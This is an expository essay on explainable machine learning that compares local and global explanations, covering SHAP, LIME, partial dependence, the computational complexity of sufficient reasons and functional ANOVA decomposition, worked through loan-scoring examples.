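Suppose two lenders use age to score applicants. The first adds 10 points for the older half of its applicants and subtracts 10 for the younger half. The second adds 10 points for the middle half by age and subtracts 10 for the youngest and oldest quarters. The average size of age's contribution is 10 points at both lenders, so an importance score based on that average would be the same. But a 75-year-old gains 10 points at the first lender and loses 10 at the second. Local explanations for a few applicants of different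 ages would show the difference.

A curve for age would reveal it too, an objection Hiabu and colleagues raise themselves. Friedman published partial dependence curves in 2001, the same year as Breiman's work on permutation importance and 15 years before LIME. The weakness of importance scores can therefore explain why researchers wanted something better, but not why they chose local explanations over curves.

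Interactions may be part of the reason most methods are local. As the changed loan score showed, when features interact, partial dependence curves can give the wrong total for an applicant, whereas SHAP values still add up to the right one. People who wanted to explain individual predictions from a model with many interactions therefore had a good reason to prefer SHAP to the curves.

The evidence for the shift is thin. Hiabu and colleagues are specialists describing their own field, and they give no count of papers by year. Even if they are right about research on methods, applied work has not shifted everywhere. Three-quarters of the palliative-care studies that explained their models still ranked features by importance.

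### Errors in short summaries

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical version of the argument that a short summary must be wrong somewhere. Rao treats both the model f and its explanation g as functions that turn inputs into predictions. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Then

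if K(g) < K(f), there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

If g gave the same prediction as f for every input, the two would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in a limited region. The changed loan score is an example:

score = 50 + 2 × (income in thousands − 40) − 10 × (missed payments − 1) − (income in thousands − 40) × (missed payments − 1)

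For applicants with three missed payments, the last term is −2 × (income − 40), which cancels the +2 × (income − 40) earlier in the formula and leaves 50 − 20 = 30. The statement "everyone with three missed payments scores 30, whatever their income" is much shorter than the formula and exactly right for those applicants. But most other applicants don't score 30. An applicant with an average income and one missed payment scores 50.

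The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it does not establish how large the error is or where it occurs. A global explanation might be wrong by a fraction of a point, or only for combinations of features that no applicant has, and still be good enough for an auditor. Rao also shows, more worryingly for global explanations, that for smooth functions in general, the complexity needed to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A particular model may be far simpler than this suggests, as the original loan score is, but a lender with hundreds of features cannot assume that its model is.

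The argument also applies to some local methods better than others. LIME fits a simple function that makes predictions for nearby cases, which matches Rao's definition of an explanation. The definition does not cover a list of SHAP values for one applicant, because the list makes no prediction about anyone else. Program length is an imperfect measure of how easy an explanation is to understand, since a very short program can be hard to follow.

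Little evidence suggests that concern about accuracy led people to choose local explanations. More than 58% of the articles that Saarela and Podgorelec reviewed did not evaluate their explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Some developers of local methods may have been concerned about inaccurate summaries, but many users apparently did not compare the accuracy of the alternatives.

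### Inputs without a fixed meaning

A curve for income is useful because income means the same thing for every applicant. The top left pixel of a photograph might show sky in one picture and a face in another, so the average effect of brightening it would be almost meaningless. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the related point that a pixel in isolation gives no relevant clue to a model's decision. A local explanation can avoid the problem by colouring the areas of one image that mattered most, because the viewer can see what those areas contain.

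The same problem arises with text if a model reads words in order, since the tenth word of a message could be anything. A model that only records which words are present avoids this problem. In the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined with LIME, for example, "Posting" was the same feature in every post, so a global importance score for it would have made sense. According to Calderon and Reichart, the range of possible texts is also so vast that a global explanation in terms of raw text is hard to give.

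*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* concludes that local methods are particularly suited to images and text, and global methods to tables of data. Differences between fields fit this pattern. In the dental imaging review, where local explanations dominate, Grad-CAM was the most common method, accounting for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods. It colours the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. Global explanations were more common in the fall-risk studies, whose models often relied on named gait measurements, such as walking speed, that mean the same thing for every patient.

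This is indirect evidence, because the fields also differ in their customs and purposes. A stronger test would compare studies of images and tables within one field, or break down a large sample by type of data. Saarela and Podgorelec report which methods authors tend to use for each type of data, but not how often the explanations are local. They also found that SHAP and LIME are frequent choices for tables, where features have fixed meanings and a global curve would work, so the lack of fixed meanings in pixels and words cannot explain that preference.

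Concept-based methods may partly remove the obstacle. "Has wheels" means the same in every photograph, wherever the wheels appear, so a researcher can measure how much wheels generally affect a model's predictions. Calderon and Reichart say that concept-based explanations naturally support global explanations. Researchers who work with images seem especially interested in concept-based methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 42% of the explanation papers at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, were mainly about concepts, compared with 23% mainly about feature attribution.

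### Decisions about individuals

*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* argues that local explanations have the most practical value in anaesthesia because each decision concerns one patient at one moment. It adds that global explanations can show that a model relies on features in a way that contradicts what doctors know about the body. The argument about what doctors need is reasonable, but the review does not measure whether that need led researchers to choose local methods.

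Calderon and Reichart classed 66.5% of text-model papers in medicine and psychology as local, compared with 25% in neuroscience. This offers some support for their view that people who treat patients need local explanations and scientists need global ones.

Some of this gap may come from how the papers were coded. In 64% of the neuroscience papers, researchers used probing, which involves training a second model to find out what information a network's internal states contain. Calderon and Reichart counted probing as global whenever its scope was unclear. The need to explain individual decisions also cannot alone determine which kind of explanation researchers use, because the fall-risk and palliative-care studies mostly gave global explanations or importance rankings even though their models make predictions about individual patients.

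In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, which is usually a global aim. Only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations, so legal duties to explain decisions are unlikely to have been the main reason for their choices. Non-experts, such as most loan applicants, were among the intended audiences for 29.4% of respondents. Most respondents were academics, and people who work in banks or hospitals might have answered differently.

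Demand for global explanations may also depend on how easily people can check a prediction themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that in many studies of tasks such as judging a piece of text, users did not ask for global explanations because they could read the source. A person who sees the words a model picked out can often judge whether they support its conclusion. It is much harder to see why a value of 3.2 in a table of numbers should lead to one prediction and not another, and the survey found that users of such data valued knowing each variable's effect.

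### Popular and convenient software

Convenience is the only proposed cause supported by direct evidence from people who chose a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents for their reasons and allowed more than one. Of the respondents, 52.9% said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and only 29.4% said rigorous research and testing supported it.

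However, the survey respondents were giving their reasons for choosing a specific method *within* a class, such as feature attribution. Someone who had already decided to use feature attribution might have picked SHAP over a rival because SHAP had a better manual. This would help explain why SHAP is more popular than other attribution methods, but not why that person wanted a local explanation.

Other evidence also makes it doubtful that software favours local explanations in general. The full survey included nine more people who had used only models simple enough to understand directly, and five of them also cited ease or documentation, so convenience can evidently lead people to a model they can read as a whole. Ready-made software also exists for global methods, such as permutation importance in scikit-learn. The respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques between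 them, so a few popular packages have not taken over completely.

Convenience probably favours local explanations when people use large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, because a user can ask the model to justify an answer. Calderon and Reichart looked at papers from 2023 and 2024 outside natural language processing. Explanations in words were the main method in 48.7% of the papers that used large language models, but in only 6.2% of those that did not. They think this suggests that people who do not develop models prefer methods that require little technical skill. These explanations are local because each concerns a single output. Calderon and Reichart also note that researchers consider them unfaithful to how the model reached its answer, which makes them among the least dependable kinds of explanation.

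## Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones

Local explanations may also be more common because a global explanation, which has to hold for every input, can take longer to compute. Researchers have compared mathematically how quickly the time needed for each kind grows with the size of the problem. They found that global explanations are sometimes harder to compute and sometimes easier, depending on the model and the type of explanation.

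### Sufficient reasons

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, made the comparison with sufficient reasons. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix a prediction whatever the other features are, much like an anchor. A set S is a local sufficient reason for a case x if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every case z

where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z. S is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every x too. Any two cases that match on S then get the same prediction.

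Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a guarantor (x1), or who have both a steady job (x2) and savings (x3):

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3)

For an applicant with only a guarantor, the input is (1,0,0) and {x1} is a local sufficient reason, because the guarantor secures approval whatever the other two values are. A global sufficient reason needs all three features, because changing any one of them can change the decision. The approved input (1,0,0) differs from the refused input (0,0,0) only in x1. The approved input (0,1,1) differs from the refused input (0,0,1) only in x2, and from the refused input (0,1,0) only in x3.

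In general, the smallest global sufficient reason is the set of all features the model depends on. A model depends on a feature if changing that feature alone alters the prediction for at least one case. A global sufficient reason must include every such feature, or two cases could match on the whole set and still get different predictions. These features are also enough. If two cases match on all of them, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time, without affecting the prediction.

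The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore unique, whereas a single prediction can have many smallest local ones. For example, if a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, then for an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 such reasons.

The global set is unique, but it is often too large to be informative. A model with hundreds of features may depend on nearly all of them, even if some matter only in very rare cases. The set also doesn't rank the features or show how each one affects predictions.

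### Contrastive reasons and necessary features

A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip a prediction. The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, how far a change in someone's data would have led to a different result, is similar. For four of the lender's possible applicants, the sets from which no feature can be dropped are:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
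|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | Approve | {x1} | {x1} |
| (0,1,1) | Approve | {x2, x3} | {x2}; {x3} |
| (1,1,1) | Approve | {x1}; {x2, x3} | {x1, x2}; {x1, x3} |
| (0,0,0) | Refuse | {x1, x2}; {x1, x3} | {x1}; {x2, x3} |

A set is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it cannot flip the prediction. A global sufficient reason must therefore share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every applicant. The first two rows show that the lender's global set needs all three features, because changing x1, x2 or x3 alone is enough to flip some applicant's decision.

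Bassan and colleagues call a feature necessary for a prediction if every sufficient reason for that prediction includes it. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the prediction. The applicant with all three advantages has no necessary feature, because the guarantor alone would be enough, and so would the job and savings together. The smallest global sufficient reason consists of every feature that is necessary for at least one case.

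### Which problem is harder

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows in the worst case. Four classes matter here:

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the answer.
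- For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of evidence for a "no" answer.
- For a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, even checking the evidence for a "yes" can be a coNP-complete problem.

For models with yes-or-no features, the question "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" falls into these classes:

| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
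| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For linear classifiers, global explanations are harder to compute than local ones, as is commonly believed. Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone who reaches a threshold. To explain one approval, a program can rank the features by how many points the applicant would lose if that feature took its worst value. Starting with the largest loss, it then fixes features at the applicant's values until the applicant would pass even if all the others took their worst values.

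The global problem is harder because a feature worth very few points might still decide a borderline case. Suppose four features are worth 3, 5, 9 and 14 points, and a fifth half a point. If the threshold is 17.25, the fifth feature matters, because someone with 3 + 14 = 17 points needs the extra half point to reach it. If the threshold is 18.25, the fifth feature never matters, because no combination of the other four adds up to 18. Checking whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is called the subset sum problem. It is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that the global problem is hard.

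Many real linear models avoid this difficulty. If the points are small whole numbers, a program can list every total that applicants can reach. The type of input also matters. Bassan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the result also holds for continuous inputs, but *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that with such inputs it is easy to check whether a feature matters in a smooth additive model, a class that includes linear models. If every feature can take any value in a range, and the lender neither approves nor refuses everybody, some applicants will be right at the threshold, where even a tiny contribution decides the outcome. The smallest global sufficient reason is then the list of features with non-zero weights.

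For decision trees, the global set is easier to find because it is unique. A program can start with all the features and try to remove each one in turn, and it will reach the same set in any order. Each test is quick: a set is insufficient if two leaves of the tree give different predictions without conflicting on any feature in the set. Testing a local set is also quick, but the result depends on the order of removal, so finding the smallest set may require searching an exponential number of candidates.

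Neural networks have the same search problem, and testing even a single set is coNP-complete. Global sufficient reasons are easier to compute than local ones because they don't require the search, but they still require the tests. For a network with 100 inputs, this takes about 100 runs of a verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about a network, and any of those runs may be very slow.

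The comparison can also differ between questions about the same model. For a neural network with yes-or-no features, checking whether a feature is necessary for one prediction only requires changing it and running the model again, but checking whether it is necessary for every prediction is coNP-complete.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a different kind of global explanation, a condition that every case in a given class must meet. For example, everyone the lender refuses lacks a guarantor, so "no guarantor" is a global necessary reason for refusal. Checking such a condition is very easy for linear classifiers, even though finding a linear classifier's smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete. For neural networks, the check is coNP-complete.

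### Explanations that allow exceptions

Sufficient reasons can be much shorter if they only have to hold most of the time. A probabilistic local sufficient reason keeps the prediction the same with probability at least δ:

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ

The global version requires the average of this probability over all cases x to be at least δ. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have each advantage, independently of the others. Two random applicants who match on x1 then get the same decision 81.25% of the time, compared with 87.5% for {x1, x2} and 100% for all three features. If δ is 80%, the global explanation shrinks from three features to one.

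Adding a feature can make a local explanation worse. For example, suppose an applicant with a job but no guarantor or savings is refused. Among all applicants without a guarantor, 75% are refused. Among those who also have a job, only 50% are refused, because the other half have savings.

Adding a feature, by contrast, never lowers the global average. If a share p of a group gets approval, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature splits groups into smaller ones, which either raises the average of this probability or leaves it unchanged. A program can therefore remove features one at a time until removing any other would take the average below the threshold. No smaller subset of the remaining features would then meet the threshold.

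*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses this property to prove that a program can find such a global set in polynomial time on a fixed dataset, for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. The program runs the model once on each case, then groups and counts the cases. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks and for models that combine many trees.

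The global result does not guarantee that the set it finds is the smallest, and the set may no longer be unique once exceptions are allowed. For example, with a threshold of 85%, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are equally good explanations of the lender's model. A fixed dataset can also make a set look better than it is. If every applicant in the data has a different income, income alone appears to determine every decision because no two applicants match on it.

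Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, avoid this problem by considering all possible combinations of feature values, not just those in a dataset. Their method looks for the k features that best fix a model's predictions, and only needs to run the model on chosen inputs. It breaks the model's output, coded as +1 or −1, into a sum of patterns that each involve certain features. The probability that two cases matching on a set K get the same prediction is

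(1 + W_K) / 2

where W_K is the sum of the squared sizes of the patterns that involve only features in K. For {x1} in the lender's model, W_K is 0.625, which gives the 81.25% above. The method estimates the large patterns by sampling, discards features with little influence and searches the rest.

Koriche and Bounia tested it on small neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, each reduced to a yes-or-no value. They compared it with a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever feature helps most. In 270 runs with explanations of one to five features, their method found the best possible set 246 times and the greedy method 211 times. For COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were whether someone was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Two people who match on these get different predictions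 13.8% of the time.

The new method had only a small practical advantage over the greedy method. In its worst run, the greedy method's error rate was 1.8 percentage points above the best possible. It took a fraction of a second, whereas the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for five features. The new method's advantage in accuracy was much larger on artificial models in which features mattered only in combination. On one family of these, it found the best set in all 130 runs, while the greedy method did so in only 7 of the 120 runs with two or more relevant features.

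The method's mathematical guarantee was also very loose in these tests. It allowed an error rate up to 35 percentage points above the best possible, even though using no features gives an error of at most 50%. The theory therefore did not ensure the good results on these datasets. The method also assumes that features are independent and discrete, and it takes several hours with about 60 features.

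### Whether cost explains the preference for local methods

These are worst-case results for problems that most users of SHAP and LIME are not trying to solve. Both methods estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, not which features are enough to guarantee it, and their answers are usually approximate.

Exact SHAP values can take very long to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that the version used in popular software takes polynomial time to compute for linear regression, single decision trees and combinations of trees that predict a number. For neural networks and combinations of trees that predict a class, exact computation is intractable even in simple settings. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, is faster but has no formal guarantee of accuracy. People can use SHAP on neural networks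 because they accept approximations, so its use there doesn't show that local explanations are inherently easy to compute.

Marzouk and colleagues also find that a global version of SHAP is often as tractable as the local one. However, they average the SHAP values with their signs, so positive and negative contributions cancel out. For the original loan score, the average is zero for both income and missed payments. Averaging the sizes of the contributions gives a more useful chart. One way to do this is to calculate SHAP values for every case. Explaining 1,000 applicants takes roughly 1,000 times as long as explaining one, although using a sample of them would take less time.

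Other global methods need little computation. Suppose LIME explains one decision by running a model on 5,000 altered copies of an application. Permutation importance for a model with 10 features, using 1,000 applicants and five shuffles per feature, takes about 50,000 runs. That is as many runs as ten LIME explanations, and the result covers the whole dataset.

Computing demands are therefore a weak explanation for the general preference for local methods. They may matter to someone who needs to explain only one decision, or who wants a global account of every interaction, since the number of possible feature combinations doubles with each added feature. But they cannot explain why someone who produces hundreds of LIME explanations doesn't also calculate permutation importance.

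## Splitting a model into effects that explain both one case and the whole

In a generalized additive model, a single set of curves gives both a local and a global explanation. Researchers can split any other model into similar pieces, although some pieces depend on several features at once. These pieces show how two of the most common methods, partial dependence and SHAP values, are related.

### Generalized additive models

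A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature:

m(x) = m_0 + m_1(x1) + m_2(x2) + … + m_d(xd)

Here m_0 is a constant, usually the average prediction, and m_1(x1) is the height of the first feature's curve at the value x1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum usually gives the log-odds of a yes instead of its probability. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani, whose work on it dates from the 1980s. Newer versions differ mainly in how they learn the curves. According to *FlagGAM* (2026), explainable boosting machines build them from decision trees, while neural additive models use a neural network for each curve.

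The original loan score is an additive model whose curves are straight lines, but a curve can have any shape. A lender's curve for age might rise until 50 and then fall. Whatever their shape, the heights of the curves at one applicant's values explain that applicant's score, and the whole curves explain the model. (Gamut, the visual tool for data scientists, displays models of this kind.)

If each curve averages zero over the data, these heights are also the SHAP values. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved this for the most widely used version of SHAP, even when the features are correlated. They also trained an additive model on a public dataset and approximated its SHAP values with standard software. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

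This fails when features interact, as in the changed loan score, where no single curve for income is right for everybody. One remedy is to add a surface for each pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested such a model on 300 tabular datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. A version with only single-feature curves did worse, and adding groups of three features did not significantly improve results in early experiments.

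Pairs may therefore be enough for accuracy, but they are not always readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by popular methods have contours too irregular, and local fluctuations too sharp, for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike instead restricts every surface to a simple bump. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairs.

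### Splitting any model into components

Functional decomposition applies the same idea to a finished model of any kind. It writes the model as a sum with one component for every set of features:

m(x) = m_0 + Σ m_k(x_k) + Σ m_kj(x_k, x_j) + … = Σ_S m_S(x_S)

The first sum contains the main effects, the second the interactions between pairs of features, and later ones the interactions between three or more. The components add up exactly to the prediction. In an additive model, all the interactions are zero.

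Without a further rule, there are many ways to do this. Take a model with two features:

m = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

This looks like two main effects and an interaction. But the same model can also take the form

m = −0.5 + 2·(x1 + 0.5)·(x2 + 0.5)

which seems to have no main effects at all. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give the general formula for such rewritings. They also show that with two yes-or-no features, "both are needed" and "either is enough" can describe the same interaction once the main effects change to match. The predictions are identical, but people who read the components would come to contradictory conclusions about the model.

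Hiabu, Meyer and Wright's rule for choosing one decomposition is that averaging the model over any set of features must remove every component involving those features and leave the other components unchanged. Hiabu and colleagues prove that exactly one decomposition obeys it. To calculate the components, let v_S be the average prediction when the features in S are fixed and the others keep their distribution in the data. For two features,

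m_0 = v_0
m_1 = v_1 − v_0
m_2 = v_2 − v_0
m_12 = v_12 − v_1 − v_2 + v_0

For larger sets the signs keep alternating:

m_S(x_S) = Σ_U (−1)^(|S| − |U|) v_U(x_U)

where U runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself.

The average score under the changed loan score is 50. For the applicant with an income of 45 thousand and three missed payments, fixing only the income gives an average of 60, fixing only the missed payments gives 30, and fixing both gives the applicant's actual score of 30. The main effects are therefore +10 for income and −20 for missed payments, and the interaction is 30 − 60 − 30 + 50 = −10.

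### Partial dependence and SHAP values

The partial dependence curve for a feature is v_k, so by the formulas above it equals the intercept plus the main effect:

v_k(x_k) = m_0 + m_k(x_k)

A SHAP value contains the main effect and an equal share of every interaction that involves the feature:

φ_k(x) = m_k + (1/2) Σ m_kj + (1/3) Σ m_kjl + … + (1/d) m_1…d

The shares are equal because an interaction affects the expected prediction only once all its features are known, so the calculation assigns the whole interaction to whichever feature it reveals last. Over all possible orders, each feature comes last equally often. The applicant's interaction of −10 therefore splits into −5 for each feature, which gives SHAP values of +5 for income and −25 for missed payments.

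This result holds for interventional SHAP, which fills in unrevealed features with values from the whole dataset. The other main version, observational SHAP, uses only values that tend to occur alongside the revealed ones. The two versions agree if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each version has its own decomposition, and that the same equal sharing of effects gives its SHAP values.

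### A SHAP value of zero

Hiabu and colleagues use the model m = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 to show how SHAP values can mislead. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, so the prediction is 1 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.1. The average prediction is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because x1 and x2 average zero and the average of x1·x2 is their correlation.

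Fixing only x1 at 1 gives an average of 1, since everything that involves x2 averages out. Fixing only x2 at −0.7 gives an average of −0.7. The components follow:

| Component | Formula | Value for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of x1 | x1 − 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Main effect of x2 | x2 − 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Interaction | 2·x1·x2 + 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Prediction | | −1.1 |

Each feature gets half of the interaction, or −0.4. The SHAP value of x1 is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and that of x2 is −1.3 − 0.4 = −1.7. Together they account for the whole difference between 0.6 and −1.1.

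Raising x1 from 1 to 2 would lower the prediction from −1.1 to −1.5, even though the SHAP value of x1 is zero. The value is zero because the main effect of x1 and its share of the interaction happen to cancel out. Somebody who sees only the SHAP values might wrongly conclude that x1 had nothing to do with the prediction.

A SHAP value of zero is not always misleading in this way. In the original loan score, an applicant with an average income has a SHAP value of zero for income, which correctly indicates that their income moved their score neither above nor below the average. SHAP values measure contributions relative to the average, not how much the prediction would change if a feature did. But in an additive model, a reader who knows the curve can work out that change from the SHAP value. When features interact, the SHAP value alone does not show whether there were any effects to cancel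 out. Bordt and von Luxburg point out more generally that individual SHAP values cannot reveal whether a model consists of main effects or of complex interactions.

The main effect alone explains this case no better. Raising x1 here would lower the prediction by 0.4 per unit, but the main-effect curve for x1 suggests an increase of 1 per unit. The main effects and the intercept also add up to −0.3, well above the actual prediction of −1.1.

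Similarly, in the model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found no main effect for whether a day was a working day, even though this variable interacts strongly with the hour. Its partial dependence plot would be flat, so a reader might think that the model did not use it.

### Is a complete local explanation already global?

Hiabu and colleagues argue that a local explanation that accounts for every interaction is also a global explanation. Whether they are right depends on whether "explanation" means a method or the numbers it produces for one person.

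The claim is false if it is about one person's numbers. The complete explanation of the case above is 0.6, +0.4, −1.3 and −0.8. These numbers give the value of each component at one point, but not its shape anywhere else. The two lenders who treated missed payments differently are a simpler counterexample. Neither lender's score had interactions, so the explanation they shared was complete, yet it fitted two different rules.

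As a claim about a method, it is correct under their definition of "global", which requires each component to depend only on the features it involves. Any other case with x1 = 1 has the same main effect of +0.4 for x1. If x2 = 0.5 in that case, the SHAP value for x1 is +1.2 instead of 0, but only because the interaction is different. Someone who collects complete explanations for many cases can therefore join the main effects into a curve and the pairwise interactions into a surface, whereas ordinary SHAP values would be scattered around the curve.

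Hiabu and colleagues go too far when they claim that, if features are correlated, local explanations cannot be interpreted meaningfully unless they specify all interactions. For a model without interactions, ordinary interventional SHAP values are enough even if the features are correlated, and if the interactions are small, the values will be nearly right. Main effects and interactions can also cancel without correlation. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 would have a main effect of +1 for x1 and an interaction share of −1, so the SHAP value would again be zero.

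### Too many components

A model with d features has 2^d components. That is 1,048,576 components for 20 features and about 6 × 10²³ for the 79 features of the mortality model. Keeping only the components that involve at most two features leaves 211 for 20 features and 3,161 for 79. Even 211 plots are a lot to read, and an interaction between three or more features is hard to draw.

Exact calculation is practical if the model combines only a few features at a time. Models made of shallow decision trees do this, because a tree that splits on three features can only produce components involving those three. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of a model with two trees, one using two features and the other three. Treating the whole model at once requires 31 averages, while treating each tree separately requires 10.

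Newer algorithms have reduced the computation further. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) separates the calculations on the background data, which supply the averages, from those on the cases to explain. The computation then grows with the sum of the number of background points and the number of cases, rather than their product. With 1,000 of each, the sum is 2,000 and the product is one million. The computation still grows exponentially with the depth of the trees.

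Exact answers are also possible for models other than trees. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives a formula for the components when every feature is a category, such as a colour or a type of job. The calculation took half a second on a dataset about cars and 54 seconds on a larger one. For a neural network with many numerical features, people usually have to accept an approximation that leaves out the higher-order interactions.

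The approximation is often good on average:

- Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, decomposed tree-based models of nine real datasets. Main effects and pairs left between 0.1% and 3% of the variation in the predictions unexplained.
- Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, used a simpler method on six datasets and four kinds of model, including neural networks. Main effects and pairs, or sometimes main effects alone, accounted for at least 85% of the variation.

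These averages are more reassuring for a global explanation than for a local one, because a decomposition that captures 85% of the variation may still be badly wrong about an unusual applicant, who may most need an explanation.

Some models also rely heavily on complex interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg found high degrees of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, although it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. They then tried to recover a single interaction from an artificial model with a checkerboard pattern. With enough samples, they could precisely measure an interaction between three features, but they could only detect one between seven features, even with up to a million samples.

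### Correlated features

When features are correlated, researchers also have to choose between rules for the decomposition, and each has a drawback.

Hiabu and colleagues' rule fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. To find the main effect of age, it may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience. A model's predictions for impossible people can then affect the explanations for real people, so two models that agree on every realistic applicant can have different SHAP values.

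Observational SHAP avoids unrealistic combinations, but it can credit a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

A third rule, generalized functional ANOVA, requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. The main effects then account for as much of the model as possible, which tends to leave fewer and smaller interactions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that the resulting components may mix the effects of correlated features.

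The choice can change the answer considerably. If the two features in the example above follow a normal distribution, the three rules give these results for the same case:

| | Interventional SHAP (Hiabu and colleagues) | Observational SHAP | Generalized functional ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | +0.40 | +1.30 | +1.00 |
| Main effect of x2 | −1.30 | −1.22 | −0.98 |
| Interaction | −0.80 | −1.78 | −1.72 |
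| x1 with half the interaction | 0 | +0.41 | +0.14 |
| x2 with half the interaction | −1.70 | −2.11 | −1.84 |

In every column, the components add up to −1.7, the difference between the prediction and the average. Only one of the rules produces the SHAP value of exactly zero.

Users may not know which rule their software follows. Liu and colleagues prove that a fast version of SHAP built into the packages XGBoost and LightGBM can give different values for two trees that make identical predictions, if the features are correlated. More data does not necessarily fix this. In Bénard's simulation with correlated features, the fast method's results were closer to the functional ANOVA than to either version of SHAP, but they were noisy and mixed main effects with interactions.

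The best rule may depend on the purpose. Hiabu and colleagues designed theirs partly so that people could remove a protected feature from a finished model by deleting every component that involves it. They simulated salaries in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour added one unit of pay, and men received 20 more units for being men. The aim was to remove the 20 units but keep the 10-unit difference due to hours. Retraining the model without sex left a median gap of 29.79 units, because hours worked still indicated a person's sex. Deleting the components instead left a gap of 10.57. This works only if the assumed causal relationships are right, here that sex affects hours and both affect pay.

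### Are SHAP values really local?

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object in *VARSHAP* that SHAP values depend on the whole dataset and so can fail to reflect how a model behaves near the case being explained. Bordt and von Luxburg had similarly argued in 2022 that, contrary to popular belief, SHAP values do not approximate a model near a given case.

In the original loan score, for example, an applicant who earns 45 thousand gets +10 for income because the average applicant earns 40 thousand. If the lender starts to attract richer applicants and the average rises to 50 thousand, the applicant gets −10, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that even drawing a different sample of background data can change the explanation of the same prediction.

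This is not necessarily a fault, because SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and an applicant's income can be above one group's average and below another's. The values still explain a single prediction, so they are local in the usual sense. But anyone who gives them to an applicant should name the comparison group.

Gajewski and colleagues propose VARSHAP, which does not use this comparison. It adds small random changes to the features around the case and measures how much the variation in the prediction falls when each feature is held fixed. In their experiments on artificial and real data, it outperformed SHAP and LIME. In a linear model, however, a feature's attribution depends only on the square of its weight and the size of the random changes. Every applicant to the original lender would therefore get the same explanation, and it would not show whether income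 had raised or lowered their score. VARSHAP may help someone who wants to know which features a prediction is sensitive to, but it would be of little use to an applicant asking why they scored 40.

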